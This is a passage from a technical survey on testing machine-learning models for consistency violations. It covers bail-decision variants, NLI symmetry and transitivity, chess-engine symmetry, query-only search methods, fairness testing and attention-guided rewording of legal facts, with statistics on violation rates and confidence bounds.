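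- **Negation.** *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tests 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. JEV put both on the same side of 50% in 32 pairs, or 6.7%, and so called both true or both false. A second system did this in 57 pairs. Yet the second system's two probabilities missed adding up to one by more than 0.1 less often than JEV's did (11.9% of pairs against 19.0%). Which system is more consistent depends on whether one counts decisions or gaps in probability.
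- **Many rules at once.** Cho and colleagues ran 36 rules from their catalogue on three older models, including GPT-4. The violation rate averaged 18% and ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the rule. *LLMORPH* (2026) puts the number of test runs at 561,267, so chance in the draw hardly affects the average. But no interval allows for false alarms, which were common among the violations that they checked by hand.

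An average over rules also depends on which rules the tester included. Adding ten rules that models rarely break would lower the 18% without any change in the models.

### Ten variants of every defendant

The bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues used an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, but it illustrates the effect of testing several variants of each case. They took 1,560 real defendants from the COMPAS data and made ten altered records for each, five more serious and five less serious. Each alteration changed only one or two of four entries in the description: whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, the number of earlier crimes, the number of juvenile felony charges, and the number of juvenile misdemeanor charges. A defendant counted as inconsistent if any of the ten altered records moved the decision the wrong way.

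They ran the test at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and at 0 there is almost no randomness.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent defendants | 78 (5.0%) | 21 (1.3%) |
| 95% interval | 4.0% to 6.2% | 0.9% to 2.0% |
| Yes became no on a less serious record | 7 | 1 |
| No became yes on a more serious record | 3 | 1 |

There were only ten direct reversals between yes and no at temperature 0, so the interval around their rate is wide, from 0.3% to 1.2%. Contradictions involving the answer "undecided" fell from 68 at temperature 0 to 19 at temperature 0.5. This drop is surprising because a higher temperature adds randomness, and one model on one task is weak evidence that a higher temperature makes decisions more consistent.

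The 5.0% is a rate per defendant. Ten variants for each of the 1,560 defendants make 15,600 pairs of an original and an altered record. Each inconsistent defendant has between one and ten violating pairs, so the rate per pair is between 0.5% (78 pairs) and 5.0% (780 pairs). If each pair broke the rule independently with probability $q$, the share of defendants with at least one violation would be $1-(1-q)^{10}$, and a 5% share would mean $q$ is about 0.5%.

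The rate per pair estimates how often one randomly chosen change to a record moves the decision the wrong way, while the rate per defendant estimates how often at least one of ten such changes does. The rate per defendant would normally rise if the tester tried twenty changes, so a report that gives this rate should also give the number of changes tried per defendant.

Comparing each altered record only with the original can miss a contradiction between two altered records, but only if both are more serious than the original or both are less serious. Suppose instead that the model treats a less serious version of a defendant's record more harshly than a more serious one. The original lies between the two, so the model's decision on it must be out of order with at least one of them, and the defendant already counts as inconsistent.

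Pairs that share a defendant also affect the interval, because they aren't independent. Suppose each of the 78 defendants had five violating pairs, for a total of 390 pairs, or 2.5%. Treating the 15,600 pairs as independent draws gives an interval of roughly 2.3% to 2.7%. But only 1,560 draws were independent, and accounting for this widens the interval to about 2.0% to 3.0%. Testers often estimate the interval with a bootstrap. They draw whole cases at random from their sample, with replacement and with all variants attached, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much it varies. Both Lukassen and colleagues and Li, Miao and colleagues resample this way, by item or by source question.

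### Global and conditional rates

In the bail test, a defendant whom the model would jail on every record adds to the denominator but can never add a violation. Li, Gupta and colleagues use two rates with different denominators. The global rate, $\rho$, divides the number of violations by the number of all cases, and the conditional rate, $\tau$, divides it by the number of cases where the rule's condition holds.

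Suppose two classifiers each label 1,000 pairs of sentences in both orders. The first answers "contradiction" at least once for 50 pairs and breaks the symmetry rule on 30 of them, so $\rho$ is 3% and $\tau$ is 60%. The second answers "contradiction" at least once for 300 pairs and breaks the rule on 90 of them, so $\rho$ is 9% and $\tau$ is 30%. The first breaks the rule less often overall only because it rarely answers "contradiction".

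Li, Gupta and colleagues give full counts for one of their models, a version of BERT trained on two standard collections of labelled sentence pairs, SNLI and MultiNLI. It labelled 100,000 unlabelled pairs of image captions in both orders:

| Label for $(A,B)$ | $(B,A)$: entailment | $(B,A)$: contradiction | $(B,A)$: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 4,649 | 1,491 | 14,708 |
| Contradiction | 1,508 | 10,712 | 6,459 |
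| Neutral | 14,609 | 6,633 | 39,231 |

The model predicted "contradiction" in exactly one order for 1,491 + 1,508 + 6,459 + 6,633 = 16,091 pairs, so $\rho$ is 16.1%. It predicted "contradiction" in both orders for another 10,712 pairs, so $\tau$ is 16,091 out of 26,803, or 60.0%.

Of the 18,679 pairs that the model called contradictions in the first order, it changed its answer on 7,967 (43%) in the mirrored order. Li, Gupta and colleagues describe a rate near 60% as the chance of this happening, which overstates it a little. Their rate is the share of failures among pairs that got the "contradiction" label in at least one order. That group also includes pairs that got the label only in the second order, all of which are failures.

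The next table shows the violation rates alongside the accuracy of the same kind of model, trained on different shares of the labelled examples. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Labels used | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry $\rho$ | Symmetry $\tau$ | Transitivity $\rho$ | Transitivity $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 70.1% | 38.6% | 71.7% | 4.3% | 13.4% |
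| 5% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 25.3% | 62.4% | 4.8% | 14.8% |
| 20% | 87.8% | 80.6% | 18.6% | 64.3% | 4.4% | 14.4% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 83.5% | 18.1% | 59.6% | 4.5% | 14.8% |

Training on a hundred times more labels halved the global violation rate for symmetry, but much of that drop came from the model predicting "contradiction" less often. The transitivity rates did not improve. Accuracy was measured on different data from the violation rates, which come from caption pairs that combine randomly chosen sentences on the same topic.

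The transitivity figures combine four rules that differ greatly in difficulty. The table below covers one training run on all the labels. The last column shows how often the model would break each rule if it labelled the third pair of sentences at random, using each label as often as it actually does.

| Labels for $(A,B)$ and $(B,C)$ | Requirement for $(A,C)$ | Broken | Broken by random labels |
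|---|---|---|---|
| entailment, entailment | entailment | 16.0% | 79% |
| entailment, contradiction | contradiction | 49.6% | 81% |
| neutral, entailment | not contradiction | 9.0% | 19% |
| neutral, contradiction | not entailment | 9.3% | 21% |

The two "neutral" rules look easy for the model because they forbid only one of the three labels, and random labelling would break them about a fifth of the time. The overall rate of about 15% therefore doesn't show that the model breaks one rule in half of the cases where it applies.

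*Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports a more recent and much smaller test of symmetry in language models. The test found 49 asymmetric contradictions among pairs of mathematical sentences. The paper gives the total as 495, though the product it cites, 5 × 93, is 465. The rate is about 10% either way. That is far below BERT's 60%, but the sentences are so different that the comparison is weak evidence of how much the models have improved.

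### Violations in small trained classifiers

Christakis and colleagues used NOMOS to test classifiers trained on five kinds of data, with 5,000 tests per rule. They repeated each set of tests ten times with different random seeds and averaged the counts. For the two data sets about people, they trained a neural network and a decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. "Up" and "down" show whether the test raised or lowered the feature.

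| Feature changed | Network, up | Network, down | Tree, up | Tree, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Criminal records (accuracy: network 74%, tree 72%)* | | | | |
| Felonies | 42.9 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Misdemeanors | 619.7 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior offences | 0.5 | 0 | 90.0 | 97.2 |
| Other crimes | 289.0 | 3.0 | 91.1 | 8.0 |
| Recidivist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violent recidivist | 0.9 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| *German credit (accuracy: network 78%, tree 70%)* | | | | |
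| Amount requested | 0 | 0 | 122.3 | 75.4 |
| Credit history (up = worse) | 78.1 | 122.8 | 8.0 | 31.2 |
| Years employed | 13.5 | 30.9 | 9.1 | 40.9 |
| Instalment rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job level | 47.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

For images, speech and text, they trained one neural network each:

| Data | Accuracy | Rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97% | Removing blur must not spoil a correct label | 22.4 |
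| Spoken commands | 84% | Removing noise must not spoil a correct label | 14.2 |
| Hotel reviews | 82% | Deleting praise must not make the label more positive | 861.1 |
| Hotel reviews | 82% | Adding praise must not make it more negative | 876.1 |
| Hotel reviews | 82% | Deleting complaints must not make it more negative | 756.2 |
| Hotel reviews | 82% | Adding complaints must not make it more positive | 794.6 |

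Violation counts range from 0 to 876 out of 5,000, and a model's accuracy is a poor guide to which rules it will break. The network for criminal records mainly broke the rule about misdemeanors. The tree, with almost the same accuracy, never broke that rule but often broke the one about prior offences.

The script counts only unique violations. If it draws the same person and the same change twice, it counts the violation once, although both draws are among the 5,000 tests. Dividing the count for the misdemeanor rule by 5,000 gives 12.4%, so the network broke that rule in at least 12.4% of tests.

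The difference can be large when the test set is small. Suppose a test set holds 330 people and a rule allows only one change to each. Then 5,000 draws would include nearly everyone, about 15 times each. If 48 people, or about 15%, gave a violation, about 15% of the draws would break the rule. But the script would report 48 unique violations, which is only about 1% of 5,000.

These shares are also global rates, so they include tests in which no violation was possible. For example, a person the model already rates as low risk cannot get a lower rating after another felony, and a blurred digit that the model mislabels cannot break the blur rule. Calculating conditional rates would require the number of tests in which a violation was possible.

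### A chess engine on positions from master games

Leela Chess Zero scores chess positions from −1 to 1 rather than classifying them, but its results show how rare violations can be in a very strong system. Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 positions from a database of games between strong players. They compared Leela's scores before and after a forced move (the only legal move in a position), and for a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped.

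| Difference in score | Forced move | Mirrored position |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.05 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| above 0.1 | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| above 0.25 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| above 0.5 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| above 0.75 | under 0.01% | 0 |
| above 1.0 | under 0.01% | 0 |

One could turn Leela into a classifier by using only the sign of its score, which shows which player it favours. Two scores that differ by more than 1 always favour different players, because scores on the same side of 0 differ by at most 1. Scores that differ by 1 or less may or may not favour different players, so the table doesn't give the exact rate of contradictory decisions, though that rate is probably small.

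Leela examines possible continuations before it scores a position, and these tests allowed it 400 search steps. Allowing eight times as many steps reduced the number of violations by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

### When a test finds no violation

Leela's scores for mirrored positions never differed by more than 0.75. This does not prove that they never will, but it does limit how often it can happen. Suppose that the true violation rate is $p$ and that the tester draws $n$ cases independently. The chance of seeing no violation is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were large, a clean result would be very unlikely, so one can rule out every $p$ for which the chance is below 5%. The boundary is where

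$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If there are no violations in $n$ tests, the violation rate is at most about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 400,000 positions, this limit is 0.00075%, or fewer than 8 in a million. For 5,000 tests, it is 0.06%, or 60 in 100,000. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a violation.

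In the bound $3/n$, $n$ must be the number of independent cases in which the rule could fail. Christakis and colleagues found no violations of some rules in ten sets of 5,000 tests, which would give a bound of $3/50{,}000$, or 0.006%, if the tests were independent. But the tests reuse the same people. If the test set held 330 people, the bound for new people from the same source would be about $3/330$, or 0.9%, however many tests were drawn from it. If a rule's condition held in only 40 of 5,000 tests, the violation rate when the condition holds could still be as high as about 7%.

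Small control tests have the same weakness. Li, Miao and colleagues sent GPT-6 Astra 96 repeated requests to see whether its verdicts changed by chance, and none did. The true rate of chance changes could still be as high as about 3%, which is more than the 1.3% of RewardBench verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. The control therefore cannot rule out that chance alone produced those changes. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that another judge departed from its usual verdict in 6–8% of identical repeats.

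The bound also applies only to cases drawn from the same source. Positions without pawns, for example, hardly ever occur in master games. When Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random and rotated or mirrored the boards, Leela's scores for the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.75 in 0.02% of cases. A search aimed at such boards found more of these differences.

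## Searching for violations with queries alone

Companies often let outsiders send inputs to a model and see its outputs, but not its parameters. A tester with this query-only access can still search for violations. Search methods differ mainly in how much they use earlier results to choose the next input.

### Random pairs

Property-based testing only queries the model. The tester writes down a rule's condition $P$ and conclusion $Q$, and a program draws random inputs that satisfy $P$ and checks whether the model's outputs satisfy $Q$. NOMOS works this way, as does Hypothesis, a Python version of the older tool QuickCheck.

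The chance of finding a violation depends on the share of possible pairs that break the rule. The example loan model from Sharma and Wehrheim breaks the rule when the income is at least \$30,000 but under \$50,000 and the contract rises from below 10 to 10 or more. Suppose a tester draws incomes evenly between \$0 and \$100,000, a first contract from 1 to 40, and a second contract between the first one and 40. About 4% of these pairs break the rule, so 100 draws find a violation 98% of the time. If the fault affected only incomes between \$30,000 and \$31,000, 1,000 draws would miss it 14% of the time. If the affected band were \$100 wide, 1,000 draws would miss it 82% of the time.

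Random draws can also fail to satisfy the rule's condition. Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *MLCheck*, tried Hypothesis on classifiers of handwritten digits. They had planted a fault in the classifiers by adding training images that all had the same label, such as 4, and the same fixed values in a few pixels (the "trigger"). They then searched for images that contained the trigger but got a different label. Such an image shows the planted fault failing rather than an error by the classifier, but the search problem is the same. Hypothesis typically ran for about 40 minutes and then reported that it could not satisfy the condition. Sharma and colleagues suspect that 100 pixels were too many for it.

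A program that writes the trigger into every image and randomizes only the other pixels would never have to discard an image. Similarly, copying an applicant and raising one feature is a better way to test a monotonicity rule than drawing two applicants and hoping they agree on everything else.

### Spreading the pairs out

Adaptive random testing chooses new inputs based on the earlier ones, but not on the model's answers to them. It tries to cover the space of possible tests evenly by making each new pair of inputs as different as possible from the earlier pairs. Sharma and Wehrheim's version for monotonicity rules starts with 100 random pairs. It then draws 50 candidate pairs, measures how far each is from the nearest earlier pair, and keeps the one with the largest distance. It repeats this until it has 1,000 pairs.

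The method needs a distance between pairs. Write $E(x, x')$ for the ordinary straight-line distance between two inputs, and $m_{x,x'}$ for the point halfway between them. Sharma and Wehrheim define

$$\text{dist}\big((x,x'),(z,z')\big) = \frac{|E(x,x') - E(z,z')|}{2} + \frac{E(m_{x,x'}, m_{z,z'})}{2}.$$

Two pairs are far apart if one is much wider than the other, or if they lie in different places. For example, suppose two applicants both earn 30 (in thousands of dollars) and have contracts of 9 and 10. A pair with the same income and contracts of 5 and 20 is at distance $14/2 + 3/2 = 8.5$ from them. A pair with an income of 60 and contracts of 9 and 10 is at distance $0/2 + 30/2 = 15$, so the method would test the pair earning 60 first. If income were in dollars, contracts would hardly affect the distance, so a tester should first put the features on comparable scales.

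Building 1,000 pairs with these settings takes about 25 million distance calculations. This is worthwhile if each query to the model is slow or expensive. If queries are fast and cheap, the same computing time could be used to test many more random pairs.

### Testing through a copied model

Sharma and Wehrheim's main method learns from the model's answers. It trains a simpler model to imitate the one under test, looks for violations in the imitation, and tries them on the real model. It works as follows:

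1. Query the real model on many inputs and record its answers. In their experiments, 90% of these inputs were random and 10% came from the training data.
2. Train a decision tree on the recorded answers.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas and ask a logic solver for a pair that breaks the rule. A logic solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of constraints, and it can often prove that no such values exist.
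4. Ask for more such pairs by adding constraints that exclude the ones already found.
5. Try every pair on the real model, and stop if one of them breaks the rule there.
6. If none does, add the real model's answers to the training data wherever they differ from the tree's, train a new tree and return to step 3.

The search gives up when it has tried 1,000 pairs or when the solver finds no new ones.

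Suppose that the copied tree is the loan model above. Write $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the contracts of two applicants, $s_1$ and $s_2$ for their incomes, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ for their loans, with 0 for none, 1 for medium and 2 for high. For the first applicant, the tree becomes four formulas:

- If $c_1 < 10$ and $s_1 < 30$, then $d_1 = 0$.
- If $c_1 < 10$ and $s_1 \ge 30$, then $d_1 = 2$.
- If $c_1 \ge 10$ and $s_1 < 50$, then $d_1 = 1$.
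- If $c_1 \ge 10$ and $s_1 \ge 50$, then $d_1 = 2$.

The second applicant gets the same four formulas with $c_2$, $s_2$ and $d_2$. The tester then adds the condition of the rule and the opposite of its conclusion:

$$c_1 \le c_2, \qquad s_1 = s_2, \qquad d_1 > d_2.$$

The solver Z3 returns two applicants, both with an income of 30. The first has a contract of 9 and a high loan, and the second has a contract of 10 and a medium loan. The tester then queries the real model about both applicants. If the model also gives "high" and "medium", the search has found a violation. If it gives "high" to both, the tree was wrong about the second applicant, and the model's output goes into the training data for the next tree. Every violation the method reports has therefore occurred in the real model, however poorly the tree copies it.

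Training a new tree takes time, so step 4 first collects several candidates. One way is to forbid a value the solver has just used. When Sharma and Wehrheim forbade a first contract of 9, the solver returned 8, and then 7. Another way is to reverse a condition on the path an applicant takes through the tree, which pushes the search into other branches. In the loan tree, reversing any one of the four conditions leaves no violating pair, because every violation involves the same two branches. The first applicant's path requires a contract under 10 and an income of at least 30, and the second's requires a contract of at least 10 and an income under 50.

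Larger trees can have violations in many branches. In the experiments, forbidding values generally worked better for weak monotonicity rules, and reversing conditions worked better for strong ones. Sharma and Wehrheim attribute this to weak rules tying the two inputs together so closely that few other branches remain available.

### The comparison on 90 models

Sharma and Wehrheim trained nine kinds of classifier on ten public data sets and tested the 90 models for weak group monotonicity. Each method could try up to 1,000 pairs per model, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. For each kind of classifier, the table shows the number of models, out of ten, in which each method found a violation.

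| Classifier | Property-based | Adaptive random | Copied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Random forest | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Support vector machine | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| AdaBoost | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Neural network | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Naive Bayes | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| LightGBM with monotonicity constraints | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **42** | **58** | **68** |

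The copied-model method was also the fastest on every model, even with tree training time included. But the limit of 1,000 pairs excludes the queries that produce the first tree's training data, so the three methods did not have exactly equal query budgets.

The copied-model method found violations in two LightGBM models, even though LightGBM can enforce monotonicity during training. It needed about 35 new trees on average for one and 18 for the other. Most other models needed at most ten, and about 30% needed none. Violations in the two LightGBM models are probably very rare, which would explain why 1,000 random pairs did not include any.

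Together, the three methods found violations in 77 of the 90 models. The copied-model method missed nine of these 77. All nine came from two data sets, ERA and ESL, on which the classifiers learned little. Their accuracy on the training data was below 62% for ESL and below 30% for ERA. Sharma and Wehrheim suggest that the trees generalised differently from the classifiers on such data and so imitated them badly.

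In seven of the 90 cases, the first tree satisfied the rule, so the method stopped without testing any pairs. The solver's proof in these cases applies only to the tree, and the real model may still break the rule. A tester should at least try a new tree trained on different random inputs.

### Which kind of copy

Sharma and colleagues later extended the method to other rules and added a second kind of copy, a small neural network. Logic solvers are slow on such networks, so the tool limits the copy's parameters to three decimal places. Rounding makes the copy a little less accurate but can't cause false reports, because the tool checks every pair on the real model.

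In the experiment with planted faults, the neural copy did far better than the tree. In all 20 runs for each of 16 combinations of network, trigger and target label, it found an image on which the trigger failed. The tree succeeded in at most 20% of the runs for any combination. With 1,000 altered training images, adaptive random testing succeeded in every run for nine of the 16 combinations. With 10,000 altered images, the trigger failed less often, and adaptive random testing and the tree found no failures, while the neural copy still succeeded in every run.

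The advantage over random testing disappears when violations are common. Sharma and colleagues also tested classifiers that assign several labels to the same input, using rules such as "anything labelled a dog must also be labelled an animal". On four of six neural networks, Hypothesis found violations about as reliably as searches using either copy. On the other two, Hypothesis found none, although searches using the copies found violations of two of the three rules.

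### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs, selects those closest to breaking the rule, combines and alters them, and repeats. It needs a number, called the fitness, that measures how close an input is to a violation.

Fluri and colleagues applied this to Leela, using chess positions with no pawns and the same four pieces for each side. The fitness of a board was the difference between Leela's scores for it and for the same board rotated by 180 degrees, so a perfectly consistent program would give every board a fitness of 0. They allowed Leela 1,600 search steps per position and report that its contributors considered it almost certainly superhuman at this setting.

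Each run began with 1,000 random boards and went through up to 20 generations. In each generation, the program did three things:

- It selected boards through tournaments, which the boards with higher fitness won.
- It paired boards at random and exchanged pieces between them. For example, if both players had a knight on one board and a bishop on the other, the boards could swap the knights for the bishops.
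- It made one random change to each board, such as moving a piece to an empty square, replacing a kind of piece for both players, or changing whose turn it was.

None of these changes adds pawns, so the rule about rotated boards applies to every board the search creates. The search restarted with 1,000 new random boards after 20 generations, or earlier if it met a stopping criterion, and ended once it had examined 50,000 positions in total.

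The table compares this search with 50,000 randomly generated boards. Each column shows the share of boards for which the two scores differed by more than the given amount.

| Method | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.0% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Evolutionary, run 1 | 8.9% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Evolutionary, run 2 | 8.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
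| Evolutionary, run 3 | 8.5% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 0% |

Evolutionary search found fewer small differences than random sampling did, about as many above 0.1, and many more large ones. Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times more failures, which matches the first run's result for differences above 0.75. The second run found about 20 times as many as random sampling did. These ratios are rough, because 0.01% of 50,000 boards is only about five boards.

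The two methods may not have tested the same symmetries. The evolutionary search used only the 180-degree rotation, but Fluri and colleagues describe their random check as taking the largest difference over seven rotations and reflections. If the random row in the table follows that description, random sampling had seven chances to find a difference on each board, and evolutionary search had one. Random sampling would also have needed eight scores per board instead of two, or 400,000 in total instead of 100,000.

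In that case, the table understates the advantage of evolutionary search for large differences, and the result for small differences has two possible explanations. The search may spend little time on boards with small differences because selection favours boards with large ones. The same pattern could also arise because the largest of seven differences exceeds 0.05 more often than a single difference does. Scoring the random boards again with only the 180-degree rotation would show how much each explanation contributes.

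Like any searched violation rate, the percentages for evolutionary search do not estimate how often Leela would contradict itself in a game.

### Searching for unfair decisions

Much of the research on query-only search concerns discrimination. Here, a violation is a pair of people who differ only in a protected trait, such as sex or race, but get different decisions.

Checking one person takes few queries. *MAFT* (2024) runs the model on every combination of the protected traits for that person, which would be ten records for two sexes and five racial categories. Choosing whom to check is harder, because there can be too many possible inputs to try them all. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) uses data sets that allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10¹⁵ distinct inputs. At a million queries per second, trying every input would take about nine seconds for the smallest data set and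 about 130 years for the largest.

One early tool, Themis, draws people at random. Many later ones search in two phases, as the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes. In the global phase, the tool looks for some unfair decisions anywhere in the input space. In the local phase, it looks near those, because researchers expect unfair decisions to cluster. The first tool of this kind, Aequitas, uses random draws for the global phase. Other tools change how they choose or alter the starting cases:

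- SG fits a small decision tree around an individual decision and explores the tree's branches. This resembles the copied-model method, but SG's tree copies only part of the model.
- ExpGA, from *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), first looks for people whose decisions a small change is likely to make unfair. It then breeds new cases from them by evolutionary search.
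- MAFT groups the data into clusters and starts from people in different clusters, so that the finds are more diverse. It then changes each person step by step, using gradients that it estimates from queries.

Sharma and colleagues compared their tool with SG and Aequitas on two data sets, one on income (Adult) and one on credit. They trained six classifiers on each, including two kinds whose training is meant to prevent discrimination. The protected trait was gender. The table gives the average number of unfair pairs over 20 runs.

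| Data and classifier | Tree copy | Neural copy | SG | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adult* | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 102.3 | 65.2 | 30.2 | 90.8 |
| Decision tree | 214.0 | 64.3 | 225.5 | 112.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 38.4 | 69.6 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Random forest | 166.1 | 50.6 | 19.8 | 158.0 |
| Fairness-aware 1 | 0 | 5.7 | did not run | did not run |
| Fairness-aware 2 | 80.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
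| *Credit* | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 144.7 | 78.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |
| Decision tree | 396.2 | 17.8 | 239.3 | 18.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 3.0 | 39.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Random forest | 154.6 | 69.4 | 251.4 | 10.2 |
| Fairness-aware 1 | 0 | 19.9 | did not run | did not run |
| Fairness-aware 2 | 120.9 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

One of the two copies found the most unfair pairs in ten of the twelve rows, and SG found the most in the other two. Some of the leads are small compared with the variation between runs. For logistic regression on Adult, for example, the tree copy averaged 102.3 (standard error 16) and Aequitas averaged 90.8 (standard error 31).

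The fairness-aware classifiers show why testers should try both copies. In the first kind, the neural copy found unfair pairs but the tree copy found none. In the second kind, the tree copy found around a hundred and the neural copy found almost none. A tester who used only one copy would have wrongly concluded that one of these training methods worked.

Counts from different papers are hard to compare. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* counts each unfair pair as two "instances", while Sharma and colleagues count it as one. A local search can also raise the count by finding many near-copies of one unfair decision.

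Changing only the protected trait can also produce an impossible person, such as a woman recorded as a husband. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) reduces this problem by updating the features that depend on the trait. It still uses Themis, a tool introduced nine years earlier, to look for unfair decisions in neural networks. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) also uses Themis as a query-only baseline, along with SG, ExpGA and a newer tool, AFT.

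A long list of unfair pairs shows that a model discriminates in some cases, but not that it treats one group worse overall. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that these searches do not test whether differences between groups are statistically significant. If half of the pairs favour men and half favour women, the model could be unfair to many individuals and still approve the same share of each group.

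### Tests written by a language model

For questions in ordinary language, a language model can write the test cases. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4 examples that people had written and had it produce more forecasting questions, which people then filtered. Some of these questions tested Bayes' rule, which says that for any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A),$$

where $\Pr(A \mid B)$ is the probability of $A$ if $B$ happens. For example, $A$ might be a party winning the presidency and $B$ the same party winning the popular vote. The model under test gets four separate questions, one for each probability.

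GPT-4 strongly violated this rule in 58.8% of 51 sets of questions, and GPT-3.5-turbo did in 68.6%. Fluri and colleagues measure the violation as the square root of the difference between the two products, so a strong violation, which is one above 0.2, only requires a difference above 0.04. Rounding alone can produce that, and GPT-4 often answers in multiples of 5%. For example, a perfectly consistent forecaster might believe that $\Pr(A)$ is 53%, $\Pr(B \mid A)$ is 88%, $\Pr(B)$ is 52% and $\Pr(A \mid B)$ is 89.7%. Rounded to the nearest 5%, these become 55%, 90%, 50% and 90%, and the products become 0.495 and 0.45, which counts as a strong violation. Fluri and colleagues think that GPT-4's violations are far too large for rounding to matter much, which is convincing for the other rules but less so for this one.

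GPT-4 wrote some of the questions it was tested on, and a model may do better on questions that resemble its own writing. Fluri and colleagues therefore treat the violation rates as underestimates. Contradictions on these questions still count as violations, but finding few of them is weak evidence that the model is consistent.

GPT-4 wrote these questions without seeing how the tested model had answered earlier ones, so this method generated tests but did not search for violations. A tester could turn it into a search by showing GPT-4 which questions had produced the largest contradictions and asking for variations on them. These variations would replace the random changes used in evolutionary search. They would have the advantage of being sensible questions, but someone would have to check whether the rule still applied to each one.

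### Choosing a method

When the inputs are short tables with few possible values, the tester should first count the possible inputs. If there are only a few million, the tester can run a fast model on all of them and settle whether it obeys the rule.

For larger tables, random changes to real records are a good start because they take little effort and also give the ordinary violation rate. If they turn up plenty of violations, a search may add little. If 1,000 independent tests turn up none, the rate is probably below 0.3%, and finding any remaining violations requires a more directed method. The copied-model method suits this case because it needs only a few thousand queries. The tester can check the copy by comparing its predictions with the real model's on new inputs. If they often differ, adaptive random testing is safer because it doesn't depend on a copy.

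For boards, images and other inputs with many parts, evolutionary search works well if the model returns a score. If it returns only a label, every input has a fitness of 0 or 1, so selection can't guide the search until it finds its first violation by chance. Evolutionary search also uses many queries. At one cent per query, the 100,000 scores in the chess experiment would cost \$1,000, while testing 1,000 random pairs would cost \$20.

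For text, the number of queries is often less of a problem than whether the variants keep the original meaning, as with GAversary's heavily reworded texts. A tester with a small budget should therefore use part of it to check the variants. A tester with access to the model's internals can also choose better places to change the text, such as the fact in a legal case that the model weighs most.

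## Searching with the model's weights, and proving that no violation exists

A tester with access to a model's weights can use them, along with the intermediate values the model computes, to find which part of an input to change. For some models, the tester can also use them to prove that no permitted change leads to a violation.

### Rewording the fact with the most weight

Fluri and colleagues compared random changes with changes chosen by looking inside a model. Their classifier takes the list of facts in a European Court of Human Rights case, written in ordinary prose, and predicts whether a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. A version of BERT trained on legal texts turns each fact into a list of numbers. An attention layer gives each fact a weight, and a final layer turns the weighted facts into a probability of a breach. Fluri and colleagues trained only the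 last two layers, and the classifier got 81.6% of its test cases right.

For 500 test cases, they tested whether rewording a single fact, with the GPT-3.5-turbo procedure described earlier, changed the decision. In the random arm, they drew ten facts from each case and tried three rewordings of each, for 30 tests per case. They left out very short facts, which are hard to reword, and the first fact, which is nearly the same in every case. In the other arm, they tried three rewordings of only the fact with the highest attention weight.

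Random rewordings changed only decisions whose original probability was close to 50%. Rewording the most heavily weighted fact changed half of the "no breach" decisions and 7% of the "breach" decisions, using a tenth as many tests. Random rewording could also pick that fact, but in a case with 40 eligible facts, only about one test in 40 would.

Fluri and colleagues interpret the gap between 50% and 7% as a strong bias towards predicting a breach. On the test set, 81.4% of the model's "breach" predictions were right, and it caught 93.3% of the actual breaches. Together with the accuracy of 81.6%, these figures imply that about two thirds of the test cases were breaches, and that about 82% of the "no breach" predictions were right. The two answers were therefore almost equally reliable on the test set, but "no breach" was about seven times easier to overturn.

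There are two possible explanations. Rewording may tend to raise the probability of a breach, whatever the fact. Or the "no breach" probabilities may lie closer to 50%, so that shifts of the same size overturn more of them. The average shift over all the tests would help distinguish these explanations, since it should be clearly positive under the first and near zero under the second. Either way, a court using this model should check its "no breach" answers first.

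Some of the changed decisions may be false alarms. Slightly rewording the fact that decides a case is more likely to matter legally than slightly rewording a random fact, and Fluri and colleagues accept that their manual check may have missed some faulty rewordings.

Reading the attention weights takes a single run of the model. A tester with query-only access could get similar information by deleting each fact in turn and recording how much the probability changes, which takes 41 queries for a case with 40 facts. Deleting facts might work better, because a fact can have a high attention weight but little effect on the final layer.

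### Following the gradient of a rule

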